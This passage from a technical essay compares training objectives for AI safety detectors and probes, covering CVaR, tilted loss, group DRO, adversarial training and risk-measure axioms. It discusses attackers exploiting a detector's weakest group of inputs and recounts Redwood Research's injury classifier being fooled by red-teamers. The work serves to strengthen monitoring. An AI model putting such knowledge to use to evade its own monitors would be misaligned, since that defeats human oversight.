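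Liu and colleagues found a larger effect. They took a tail-training method from earlier work and trained a separate 70-million-parameter model for each of several tail fractions (α). On a task that rewards harmless responses, the policy trained at α = 10% scored 8.48 on its worst 20% of responses, compared with 5.57 for one trained at α = 90%, which is close to ordinary average training. The spread across five random seeds was about 0.2. The α = 10% policy also scored higher on the worst 80%, with 9.14 compared with 8.74. There was a possible disadvantage on a task that rewards positive film reviews, where the α = 10% policy scored lower on the worst 80%, with 0.79 compared with 0.89. That gap is well within the spread of about 0.25.

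They also trained one policy that accepts α as an input, so that users can choose the degree of caution after training. With α set to 20%, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of responses, nearly the same as the 8.58 of a policy trained only for that level. Accepting α as an input added about 1% to the number of parameters. If the technique carried over to detectors, it would weaken one practical argument for average loss, namely that a threshold, unlike a training objective, is easy to change later.

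Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so a rare kind of prompt keeps its small weight in the objective however badly the model handles it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) pools the costs of responses across all prompts, which is closer to what a detector's tail loss would do.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to be helpful while making its distribution of harm costs lower than that of a reference model. Versions of the method weighted parts of the distribution differently. With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 92% with equal weights. The figure for Safe RLHF, a standard method that limits the average cost, was 93%. These safety judgements came from the same cost model that guided the training.

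The CVaR version did better than Safe RLHF in the tail but had a worse average cost, and its responses got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, an independent judge preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. This 3.7-point difference is smaller than the spreads of 7.8 and 6.6 points.

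It is unclear how far this applies to detectors, which cannot control their inputs and must score every one. A policy can avoid its worst outcomes by refusing or writing blander text, and the loss of helpfulness in the CVaR version is consistent with that.

### Tail training of detectors

A direct test would be to train the same probe or safety classifier on the average loss, CVaR and the tilted loss, set each threshold to give the same false alarm rate, and compare the miss rates. Such comparisons appear to be rare. Vitt and colleagues compared their risk-averse classifiers with ones trained on more familiar losses, but on general classification data. Researchers have also trained dictionaries on the tilted loss, and group benchmarks measure a classifier's accuracy on its worst group, but neither compares miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

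*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) is relevant to this question but does not test it. It describes linear probes that detect undesirable text from a language model's activations, so that another step can edit those activations. The training loss is a smoothed, weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate, and a larger weight on the miss rate makes the probe more likely to flag text. But each rate is an average over all the examples in its class, so a rare kind of undesirable text counts only in proportion to its share of the undesirable examples. The loss can therefore put more weight on catching harm in general, but not specifically on the kinds of harm that the probe handles worst.

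## The case for minimising worst-case loss

Supporters of a worst-case objective would train a detector on whatever it handles worst, however rare that is in the training data. They have in mind situations where an attacker chooses the inputs, so the frequencies in the training data don't predict what the detector will face, and situations where even a single failure would be intolerable.

### Two detectors

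Suppose one kind of harm makes up 1% of the harmful training examples, and two detectors have the same false alarm rate but different miss rates.

| Miss rate | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare kind of harm | 60% | 5% |
| All other harm | 1% | 3% |
| Overall | 1.59% | 3.02% |
| Higher of the two groups | 60% | 5% |

A does better on the average, and B does better on the group maximum. If people send harmful inputs in the same proportions as the training data, A lets less harm through, and it continues to do so until the rare kind reaches about 3.5% of harmful inputs. But an attacker who discovers A's weakness can send only the rare kind, and 60% of those attempts will succeed. Against B, at most 5% of attempts succeed, whichever of the two groups the attacker chooses.

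CVaR can have the same problem. If each miss counts as a loss of 1 and each detection as 0, the tail at α = 5% contains every miss by either detector. CVaR is then 0.32 for A and 0.60 for B, so it also favours A. The rare kind can have at most 20% of the weight in that tail, but an attacker can make it 100% of the harmful traffic.

B may be better even without an attacker. Among 10,000 harmful inputs mixed in the same proportions as the training data, it misses 55 fewer of the rare kind and 198 more of the rest. Its misses therefore do less harm overall if missing a rare input is more than 3.6 times as harmful as missing any other. A developer who knows that ratio can minimise a weighted average of the losses instead of the maximum.

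Attackers have good reason to look for such weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues note that separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models. Developers still often report only average results. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, reports F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% for probes on three benchmarks, and leaves robustness to attack for future work.

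### When one failure is too many

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the choice between average and worst-case performance depends on the stakes. If no small number of decisions matters much, developers can aim for good average performance, because they can notice mistakes and retrain the system before the damage adds up. If a system could quickly do irreversible damage, they must also prevent disastrous failures that are very rare or occur only on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano is mainly concerned with failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal, and doesn't think developers need to eliminate every error caused by confusion. A detector's misses are mostly errors of confusion, but a single miss could let through a failure caused by a wrong goal.

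In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing AI alignment into the problems of judging whether a system's actions are good and of preventing catastrophes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues define the aim as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while keeping average performance good. They note that developers might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards. A miss rate of 0.08% would still let through 800 of every million harmful inputs.

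### Three kinds of worst case

The simplest worst-case objective is the largest loss on any single training example. If θ stands for the detector's parameters, training solves

min over θ of max over i of ℓᵢ(θ)

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, recommend minimising the maximum loss for some datasets with a few rare examples among many typical ones. If each error counts as 1, a maximum below 1 means that the detector gets every training example right. An average of 0.001 over 10,000 examples allows ten errors, which could all be of the same rare kind. The paper gives conditions under which learning a few rare examples correctly is enough for good performance on new ones. However, a single wrong label can ruin the result. The objective also gives detectors A and B the same score, because each misses at least one example.

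A second objective uses the average loss within each named group, such as a topic or a style of attack, and minimises the highest of these averages:

min over θ of max over g of [average of ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples in group g]

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) starts with an opponent who can choose any mixture of the groups to maximise the model's average loss. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the proportions of the known groups.

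The third objective covers altered versions of an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

min over θ of [average over i of (max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ))]

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label and S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. For images, S might contain all changes too small to see. For a probe, it might contain small shifts in the activations. Training on this objective is called adversarial training. Because the maximum is inside the average, each example appears in its worst version but a rare kind of harm keeps its small share of the total. Adversarial training would not by itself correct detector A's neglect of the rare group.

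These maxima are part of the training objective. Some probes also take a maximum over the tokens of one conversation, but they do so to compute a score.

### Training against an opponent

Group DRO and adversarial training both alternate between an opponent, who raises the loss, and the detector, which adjusts to lower it. In group DRO, the opponent controls the weights on the groups, which start out equal. Each round has three steps:

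1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the detector to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 0.1, and η is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weight on the worse group rises from 50% to 55%. After ten updates each, it would be 87% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the extra weight improves the detector on that group, which slows the rise. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for convex losses, and report that it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

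In adversarial training, the opponent changes the input by a small step in a direction that raises the loss. If the result falls outside S, the opponent moves it back to the nearest point in S. After several steps, the detector trains on the altered input with its original label, and the process repeats with other examples.

For a linear probe, we can calculate the worst-case loss directly, without a search. If S allows any shift in the activations of length up to ε, the most harmful shift lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by ε times the length of the probe's weight vector. If that product is 1, a probability of 90% for the correct answer falls to 77%, and the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.26. Adversarial training therefore favours probes that separate the classes well without large weights.

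For larger networks, the search may fail to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that the search works well, although the result does not rule out isolated points with much higher losses. They also found that networks need much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. This could be a problem for probes, which developers value partly for their small size.

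### Comparisons on group benchmarks

The main comparisons of average, tail and group objectives date from 2019 to 2021 and use image and text classifiers from that period. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair, and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are misleading.

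*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared several objectives on all four benchmarks. The method it introduced trains one model on average loss for a limited time, then trains a second model on data with extra copies of the training examples the first model got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Average loss | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
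|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Compared with training on average loss, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points on average, and group DRO raised it by about 21. The choice of α may explain part of the difference, since CVaR tightly bounds a group's loss only if α is close to the group's share of the data. On CelebA, the best α in tuning was 0.85%, the share of blond men, and CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. On Waterbirds, the best α was 20%, about 17 times the rare group's share, and the gain was only 3 points.

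Another possible reason, according to Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, is that the examples in the tail keep changing during training. On Waterbirds, the rare group made up 1% to 10% of the CVaR tail at different times and 19% of their method's fixed list. When they updated the list every 10 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 77.1%.

CVaR and Just Train Twice do not need group labels for training, but both needed them for tuning. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 36.1% for CVaR and 40.6% for Just Train Twice.

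Rebalancing or reweighting the training data and then minimising average loss can provide some of the benefit of group DRO. On CivilComments, the benchmark closest to a safety detector's task, balancing toxic and harmless comments worked about as well as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues gave every group equal weight in the average. On Waterbirds this came close to group DRO, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% compared with 91.4%, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7%. They also prove that if the loss is convex, as it is for a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, there is a fixed set of group weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. However, finding those weights requires solving the worst-case problem first.

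### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a text detector, in a project Christiano had proposed. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury. Contractors could write any text to try to find injuries that the classifier scored as safe.

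The researchers added these failures to the training data in three rounds. The first contained about 1,500 examples that contractors wrote unaided, the second about 12,500 machine-made paraphrases, and the third about 4,900 examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes respectively.

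On ordinary test data, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so the average miss rate showed no improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to strict alarm thresholds. They flagged any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but a monitor on a public chatbot could not work with so many false alarms.

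Redwood's researchers later viewed the results less favourably. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the held-out examples that contractors had written with the tool, which suggests it had learned little from that kind of attack. One researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a passage with an explicit, severe injury that scored only 0.10%. The team suspected the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the contractors' style. They thought a larger model, more frequent retraining and more blatant examples might have helped.

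### The cost in accuracy

Protecting against the worst case usually lowers average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reduced average accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes with normally distributed features. One classifier minimises both ordinary errors and errors under attack if the classes are equally common, but no classifier can do so if one class is rarer, whatever the training method or amount of data.

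This conflict can make a detector of rare harm miss more harmful inputs. Suppose that harmless inputs have scores centred on −2 and harmful ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that 10% of inputs are harmful. A threshold of 0.55 gives the fewest errors and misses 7% of harmful inputs. If an opponent can shift any score by up to 1, the threshold with the fewest errors under attack is 1.10. Moving to it cuts total errors under attack from 8.7% to 7.0%, but raises the miss rate from 33% to 54% under attack and from 7% to 18% without one. The miss rate rises because the objective also guards against attacks that raise the scores of harmless inputs, which are nine times as common.

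The developer can correct this by specifying the error weights and the attack more carefully. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the best threshold is 0 with or without an opponent. If the opponent can alter only harmful inputs, which is more realistic, the best threshold under the original weights falls to 0.23. In this one-dimensional example, robustness affects the threshold but not the ranking, so a developer could get the same detector by training on average loss.

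### Attacks outside the stated set

A worst-case objective covers only the groups or changes that the developer has specified. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, and the groups may be too broad. Detector B's 5% miss rate on the rare kind of harm is itself an average. If all those misses use the same wording, an attacker who finds that wording will succeed every time. Sagawa and colleagues warn that if the set of groups or changes is very broad, the model may learn to handle implausible cases and do worse on real ones.

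Ordinary training data may not contain the information that a robust detector needs. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, illustrate this with inputs made of zeros and ones. Suppose that either the first digit or the second determines whether an input is harmful, but the two always match in the training data. A detector cannot learn which digit matters from any amount of such data. An attacker who flips one digit makes the two rules disagree, so any answer the detector gives is wrong under one of them, and its error rate under attack is at least 50% for one of the two rules. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this result to all but trivial classes of rules when nothing is known about how the data arise. With suitable assumptions about the data, they show that some simple rules can be learned robustly against a limited attacker.

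A kind of harm that first appears after training is outside the set, so neither the group maximum nor the average nor CVaR limits B's miss rate for it. Developers can search for new failures and add them to the training data, but Christiano thinks some will probably remain undiscovered however hard they search.

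## Which risk-measure axioms a detector's loss should satisfy

The average, VaR, CVaR, the tilted loss and the maximum are all risk measures, rules that turn a list of uncertain losses into one number. In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed axioms for financial risk measures and called measures that satisfy them "coherent". Machine learning researchers have since borrowed both the measures and the axioms. But a bank uses a risk measure to decide how much capital to hold, while a developer uses it to choose between detectors, so a good reason for an axiom in finance may not apply to detectors.

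### Six axioms

Let X and Y be lists of losses on the same examples, and let ρ(X) be the risk measure's value for X. The sum X + Y adds the two lists example by example.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | Lower losses on every example never mean a higher risk | Average plus variance |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | Adding c to every loss adds c to the risk | Sum of the losses |
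| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the risk | Tilted loss |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | The total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks | VaR |
| Convexity | ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ wρ(X) + (1 − w)ρ(Y) for w from 0 to 1 | A blend is at most as risky as the blended risks | VaR |
| Law invariance | ρ(X) = ρ(Y) if X and Y have the same distribution | It doesn't matter which examples have the high losses | Group maximum |

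A convex risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. A coherent one also satisfies positive homogeneity, and therefore subadditivity. Law invariance is a separate requirement.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) applied the axioms to robotics in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, with ρ(X) as the size of the deposit. This keeps the financial interpretation, which requires costs measured in money rather than a loss such as cross-entropy.

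Monotonicity carries over easily from finance to detectors. In finance, a position that loses at least as much as another in every outcome should need at least as much capital. Likewise, a detector that does at least as well as another on every example should never get a worse score. Majumdar and Pavone show how adding the variance to the average can violate this axiom. Four equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, for a total of 3.75. If the smallest loss rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to 3.44 because the losses are closer together. A developer who minimised this total could improve it by making the detector worse on an easy example. The tilted loss is close to an average plus a variance penalty when t is small, but it is monotone.

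Translation invariance lets a bank treat risk as an amount of capital. If the bank reserves capital equal to ρ(X), its position then has zero risk, as *On E-Backtesting* (2026) explains. This reason doesn't apply to a detector's cross-entropy loss, which can't be offset by holding capital. The axiom is still convenient when the loss includes a term that is the same for every example, such as a penalty on large probe weights. With a translation-invariant measure, the developer can add the penalty to each example's loss or to the overall risk and get the same result. With a sum over N examples, adding the penalty to each loss would count it N times.

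### The tilted loss and its units

In finance, positive homogeneity means that doubling a holding doubles its risk. For a detector, it means that the units of the loss don't matter. For example, switching cross-entropy from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every loss by 1.44. Williamson and Menon (2019) argue in *Fairness risk measures* that such a change shouldn't affect which classifier ranks best, though they call the axiom "desirable but not essential".

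The tilted loss can fail this test. For example, detector A has a loss of 0.1 on nine examples and 5 on the tenth, while detector B has a loss of 3 on all ten. With natural logarithms and t = 1, their tilted losses are 2.76 and 3, so A is better. With base-2 logarithms, A's losses become 0.14 and 7.21, and B's become 4.33. At the same t, the tilted losses are now 4.92 and 4.33, so B is better. Under CVaR at α = 20%, A is better in both units.

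The tilted loss is therefore not coherent, but it is convex. *On E-Backtesting* derives this for entropic risk, its counterpart in finance, from Hölder's inequality. For positive t, the inequality gives

mean of exp(t[wX + (1 − w)Y]) ≤ [mean of exp(tX)]^w × [mean of exp(tY)]^(1 − w)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t turns this into the convexity axiom.

The lack of homogeneity is easy to manage. Multiplying the losses by k has the same effect on training as multiplying t by k, so a developer who rescales the loss by k can divide t by k and get the same detector. But a setting such as t = 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the loss, whereas α = 5% always refers to the worst 5% of examples.

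The entropic value at risk is a coherent risk measure built from the tilted loss. The tilted loss plus log(1/α)/t is an upper bound on the average loss of a group with share α, and the entropic value at risk is the lowest value of this bound over all t. Williamson and Menon list it among the measures worth studying for classifiers. For the ten losses and α = 20%, the bound is lowest when t is about 0.85, where it equals 4.34, well above the CVaR of 2.55.

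### How VaR hides failures

The usual argument for subadditivity is that if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator should be able to assume that the whole bank holds enough. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) consider subadditivity so basic that they refuse to call VaR, which can violate it, a risk measure, and they compare using VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer.

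Suppose that two parts of a system fail independently, each with probability 4%, and that each failure adds 100 to the loss. Let α be 5%.

| Measure | Each part alone | Sum of the two values | Both parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

For either part alone, the chance of a loss is below 5%, so VaR is 0. The chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so VaR for the whole system is 100, even though the VaRs of the two parts sum to 0.

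CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. For one part, these are 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, which average 80. For the whole system, they are 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, which average 103.2. Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that CVaR is always subadditive. For the k examples with the largest total losses, the losses in X cannot add up to more than the k largest losses in X, and the same is true of Y.

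It is less clear why subadditivity should matter for a detector, which has no branches and holds no capital. Majumdar and Pavone question the axiom in cases where a robot can't perform two tasks separately, such as keeping its torso upright and its gaze on a target. A dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty are similar, because every activation incurs both, so nobody needs to know the risk from each alone.

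Subadditivity matters more when developers report results by topic. Suppose a test set of 100 examples contains four failures on weapons prompts and four on cyberattack prompts, each with a loss of 100. If a developer measures each topic separately by setting all other losses to zero, VaR at α = 5% is 0 for both topics, but it is 100 for the full set. Williamson and Menon defend the axiom because without it, a developer could make the risk look smaller just by dividing the data more finely. With CVaR, the topic figures never add up to less than the figure for the full set. In this example, CVaR is 80 for each topic and 100 for the full set.

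### Coherent measures as sets of shifts

The picture of an opponent who shifts weight between examples fits every coherent measure, not only the average, CVaR and the maximum. For N examples, Chouzenoux and colleagues state the result, known as the dual representation, as

ρ(X) = max over q in Q of (q₁ℓ₁ + … + q_Nℓ_N)

where each q is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Q is the closed, convex set of lists that the opponent may use. Conversely, any such set gives a coherent measure. It is monotone because the weights are never negative, and translation invariant because they sum to 1. Doubling the losses doubles every weighted average, including the highest. Subadditivity holds because an opponent who must use the same weights for X and Y can't do better than two opponents who choose their weights separately.

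Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing which shifts in the data the detector should withstand. For the average, Q contains only the list of equal weights; for CVaR, it contains every list with no weight above 1/(αN); and for the maximum, it contains every possible list. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the same range in operations research, from a set containing only the true distribution to one containing every distribution.

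Developers can use the set to choose α. Multi-turn attacks made up 1.3% of the training data for Google's Gemini probes. If a team thought these attacks could rise to 20% of traffic, it would need a set that allows an example about 15.5 times its usual weight, so α would be about 6.5%. But this set also lets the opponent concentrate on any other 6.5% of the data, including odd harmless prompts that are unlikely to become common.

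*Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes the tilted loss's penalty on uneven weights as 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With the ten losses and t = 1, the opponent's best weights give a weighted loss of 4.69 and a penalty of 1.93, so the tilted loss is 2.76. Doubling the losses would double the reward for shifting weight but leave the penalty for a given shift unchanged, so the tilted loss is not positively homogeneous.

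VaR has no such set. No fixed collection of shifts corresponds to minimising it.

### Kusuoka's theorem

Law invariance narrows the choice of risk measure. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) notes that when all examples have equal weight, two lists of losses have the same distribution only if one is a reordering of the other. A law-invariant measure therefore depends only on the sorted losses.

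In 2001, Shigeo Kusuoka proved that every coherent, law-invariant risk measure can be built from CVaRs. Each such measure is the highest value in some family of weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions (summarised in Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer, 2025, *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport*). The original theorem applies to probability spaces that can be divided without limit, but Vitt and colleagues note that it extends to finite samples of equally likely observations.

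A simple mixture gives half the weight to the ordinary average, which is CVaR at α = 100%, and half to CVaR at α = 20%. For the ten losses, this gives (0.59 + 2.55)/2, or 1.57. The two largest losses get a weight of 30% each, and the other eight get 5% each. In any such mixture, a larger loss gets at least as much weight as a smaller one, so the measure can't give less weight to an extreme loss caused by a wrong label.

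*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) interprets the theorem to mean that choosing a coherent, law-invariant measure amounts to deciding how much to care about the worst subpopulations of different sizes. A developer who requires both coherence and law invariance can choose the tail fractions and their weights, but cannot prioritize a particular kind of example.

### Whether it matters which examples fail

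*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) describes law invariance as the property that makes risk measures applicable in practice, because it lets financial analysts assess a position from its estimated loss distribution. Law invariance is also reasonable when losses are in money, since a dollar lost on bonds is worth as much as a dollar lost on shares.

A detector's missed harmful cases and false alarms are not interchangeable. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful cases and 9,900 harmless ones, and every error counts as a loss of 1. One detector misses ten harmful cases and makes no other errors. Another catches all the harmful cases but raises ten false alarms. Both have ten losses of 1 and 9,990 of 0, so every law-invariant measure gives them the same score.

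| Measure | Ten misses | Ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average, with 99 times the weight on harmful cases | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Higher of the two class averages | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Half of CVaR (α = 5%) on harmful cases plus half of the average on harmless ones | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Few safety teams would consider these detectors equally good. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, Google's choice of thresholds implies that one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

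The last three measures in the table can assign the detectors different values, and all three are coherent, so a measure can give up law invariance and still satisfy the other axioms. In the weighted average, Q contains a single list of uneven weights. In the class maximum, the opponent can divide the weight between the two classes in any proportion but must spread it evenly within each class. Group DRO has the same structure with more groups. In the final row, each class has half the weight, and the opponent can concentrate on the worst harmful cases but must weight all the harmless ones equally.

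*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes a general way to build such measures. The method applies a coherent measure to each class or group and combines the results with another coherent measure. The combination satisfies versions of the coherence axioms for several lists of losses. The combining measure can also penalise classes whose risk is above average. At full strength, this penalty would raise the value for ten misses in the last row from 0.5 to 0.75.

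A defender of law invariance could reply that the loss is at fault. If the developer multiplies each loss by the cost of that kind of error, the two detectors no longer have the same distribution of losses, so a law-invariant measure can distinguish them. Majumdar and Pavone in effect do this by requiring costs in money from the start. Averaging the reweighted losses selects the same detector as the weighted average in the table. Applying CVaR to them puts the costliest errors in the tail, but the result is no longer translation invariant in the original losses, because adding 1 to each of them adds 99 to the cost of a harmful case and only 1 to that of a harmless one. In both approaches, someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the distribution of errors doesn't contain that information.

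Vitt and colleagues write that only law-invariant measures are relevant to classification. Yet they apply a separate measure to each class, so their combined objective can distinguish misses from false alarms and is law-invariant only within each class. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) generalizes this weaker property by requiring that two losses receive the same value if they have the same distribution under every scenario of interest. For a detector, the scenarios could be "the input is harmful" and "the input is harmless". According to *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025), credit-rating agencies already do something similar when they assess the distribution of losses under several economic scenarios. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that equal treatment within a given scenario is always desirable in practice. For a detector,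 that is plausible only if the classes are narrow enough, because a single class of harmful inputs would count a missed request for spam the same as a missed request for a nerve agent.

Uncertainty about the data is another reason to relax law invariance. Shen and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crisis, when questionable models of mortgage defaults led companies to underestimate their losses and hold too little capital. Two positions can have the same estimated distribution even if one estimate is based on plentiful data and the other on very little. Shen and colleagues would therefore require equal treatment only for losses whose distribution is well known. Developers of detectors usually know ordinary traffic much better than they know attacks. If they trust their estimate of the mix of harmless inputs but not of the mix of attacks, the opponent should be free to change only the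 mix of attacks. The result is a measure like the one in the table's last row, with an average for harmless cases and CVaR for harmful ones.

Williamson and Menon reach the opposite conclusion for fairness. They apply the risk measure to a list of group average losses rather than to individual losses, and they consider law invariance "clearly" desirable because a group's identity should not matter. Swapping a classifier's losses for men and women would leave it just as unfair. Safety developers do not have this reason to treat weapons and spam alike.

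Law invariance is easier to defend for groups that nobody has identified. A developer who can't say which kinds of attack will matter has no basis for weighting some more heavily than others, and CVaR protects every sufficiently large group without favouring any. This suggests using class costs or group weights where developers know which errors are worse, and law-invariant measures within those classes.

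### Convexity and neural networks

In finance, convexity favors diversification, since the risk of a mix of two portfolios is at most the weighted average of their risks. In machine learning, it is useful mainly because it makes training easier. Chouzenoux and colleagues prove that if each example's loss is convex in the detector's parameters, then any convex risk measure of those losses is convex in the parameters too. Halfway between two settings of the parameters, the loss on each example is at most the average of its losses at the two settings. By monotonicity, the risk at the midpoint is at most the risk of these averaged losses, which is at most the average of the two risks by convexity of the risk measure. The same argument works for any other point between the two settings.

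The result covers a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, but not multi-layer neural networks such as text classifiers. The loss on a single example is not convex in such a network's parameters, so the first step of the proof fails. Training the network may stop at a poor solution whether the objective is the average, CVaR or the maximum.

Convexity still helps when a developer combines the scores of several networks. Cross-entropy is convex in a detector's log-odds, however the detector computes them. If the developer averages the log-odds that two networks assign to the same inputs, the combined detector's risk under any convex measure is at most the average of the two networks' risks.

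Suppose two detectors each have a loss of 5 on one of ten examples and 0.1 on the rest, but fail on different examples. Averaging their log-odds gives a loss of 1.60 on those two examples and 0.1 on the other eight. At α = 10%, CVaR falls from 5 to 1.60, but VaR rises from 0.1 to 1.60, so a developer who relied on VaR would reject the combination. Averaging scores is the closest that detectors come to a diversified portfolio, and it gives a reason to prefer convex measures even for neural networks. Convexity's guarantee doesn't extend to averaging the networks' parameters, which can produce a detector worse than either.

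## When a different objective yields a different detector

The average, CVaR and the tilted loss often favour the same detector, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as 0, the detector with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, whatever the tail fraction, so a developer who measures success this way gains nothing from a tail objective. This result depends on several conditions that real detectors do not always meet.

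### When every error counts the same

Suppose a detector makes errors on a share e of N examples, and the tail holds the worst αN. If e is at most α, the tail contains all eN errors, and the other losses in it are 0. CVaR is then eN/(αN), or e/α. If e is greater than α, every example in the tail is an error and CVaR is 1. Therefore

CVaR = min(1, e/α)

This value never falls as e rises, so no detector has a lower CVaR than the one with the lowest error rate. At α = 5%, error rates of 1%, 2% and 4% give CVaRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the best available detector has an error rate below 5%, the same detectors minimise both error rate and CVaR. Otherwise, CVaR is 1 for every detector, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

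*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved the equivalence for distributionally robust objectives in which the opponent may choose any distribution within a set distance of the training data, measured by an f-divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derived the formula for CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extended the result to VaR, the tilted loss and a wider class of measures.

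The result is so general because of law invariance. When losses can only be 0 or 1, the error rate determines their distribution, so any law-invariant measure depends only on the error rate. If the measure is also monotone, it cannot fall as the error rate rises. For example, if e is the error rate, the tilted loss becomes (1/t) × log[1 + e(exp(t) − 1)], which always rises with e.

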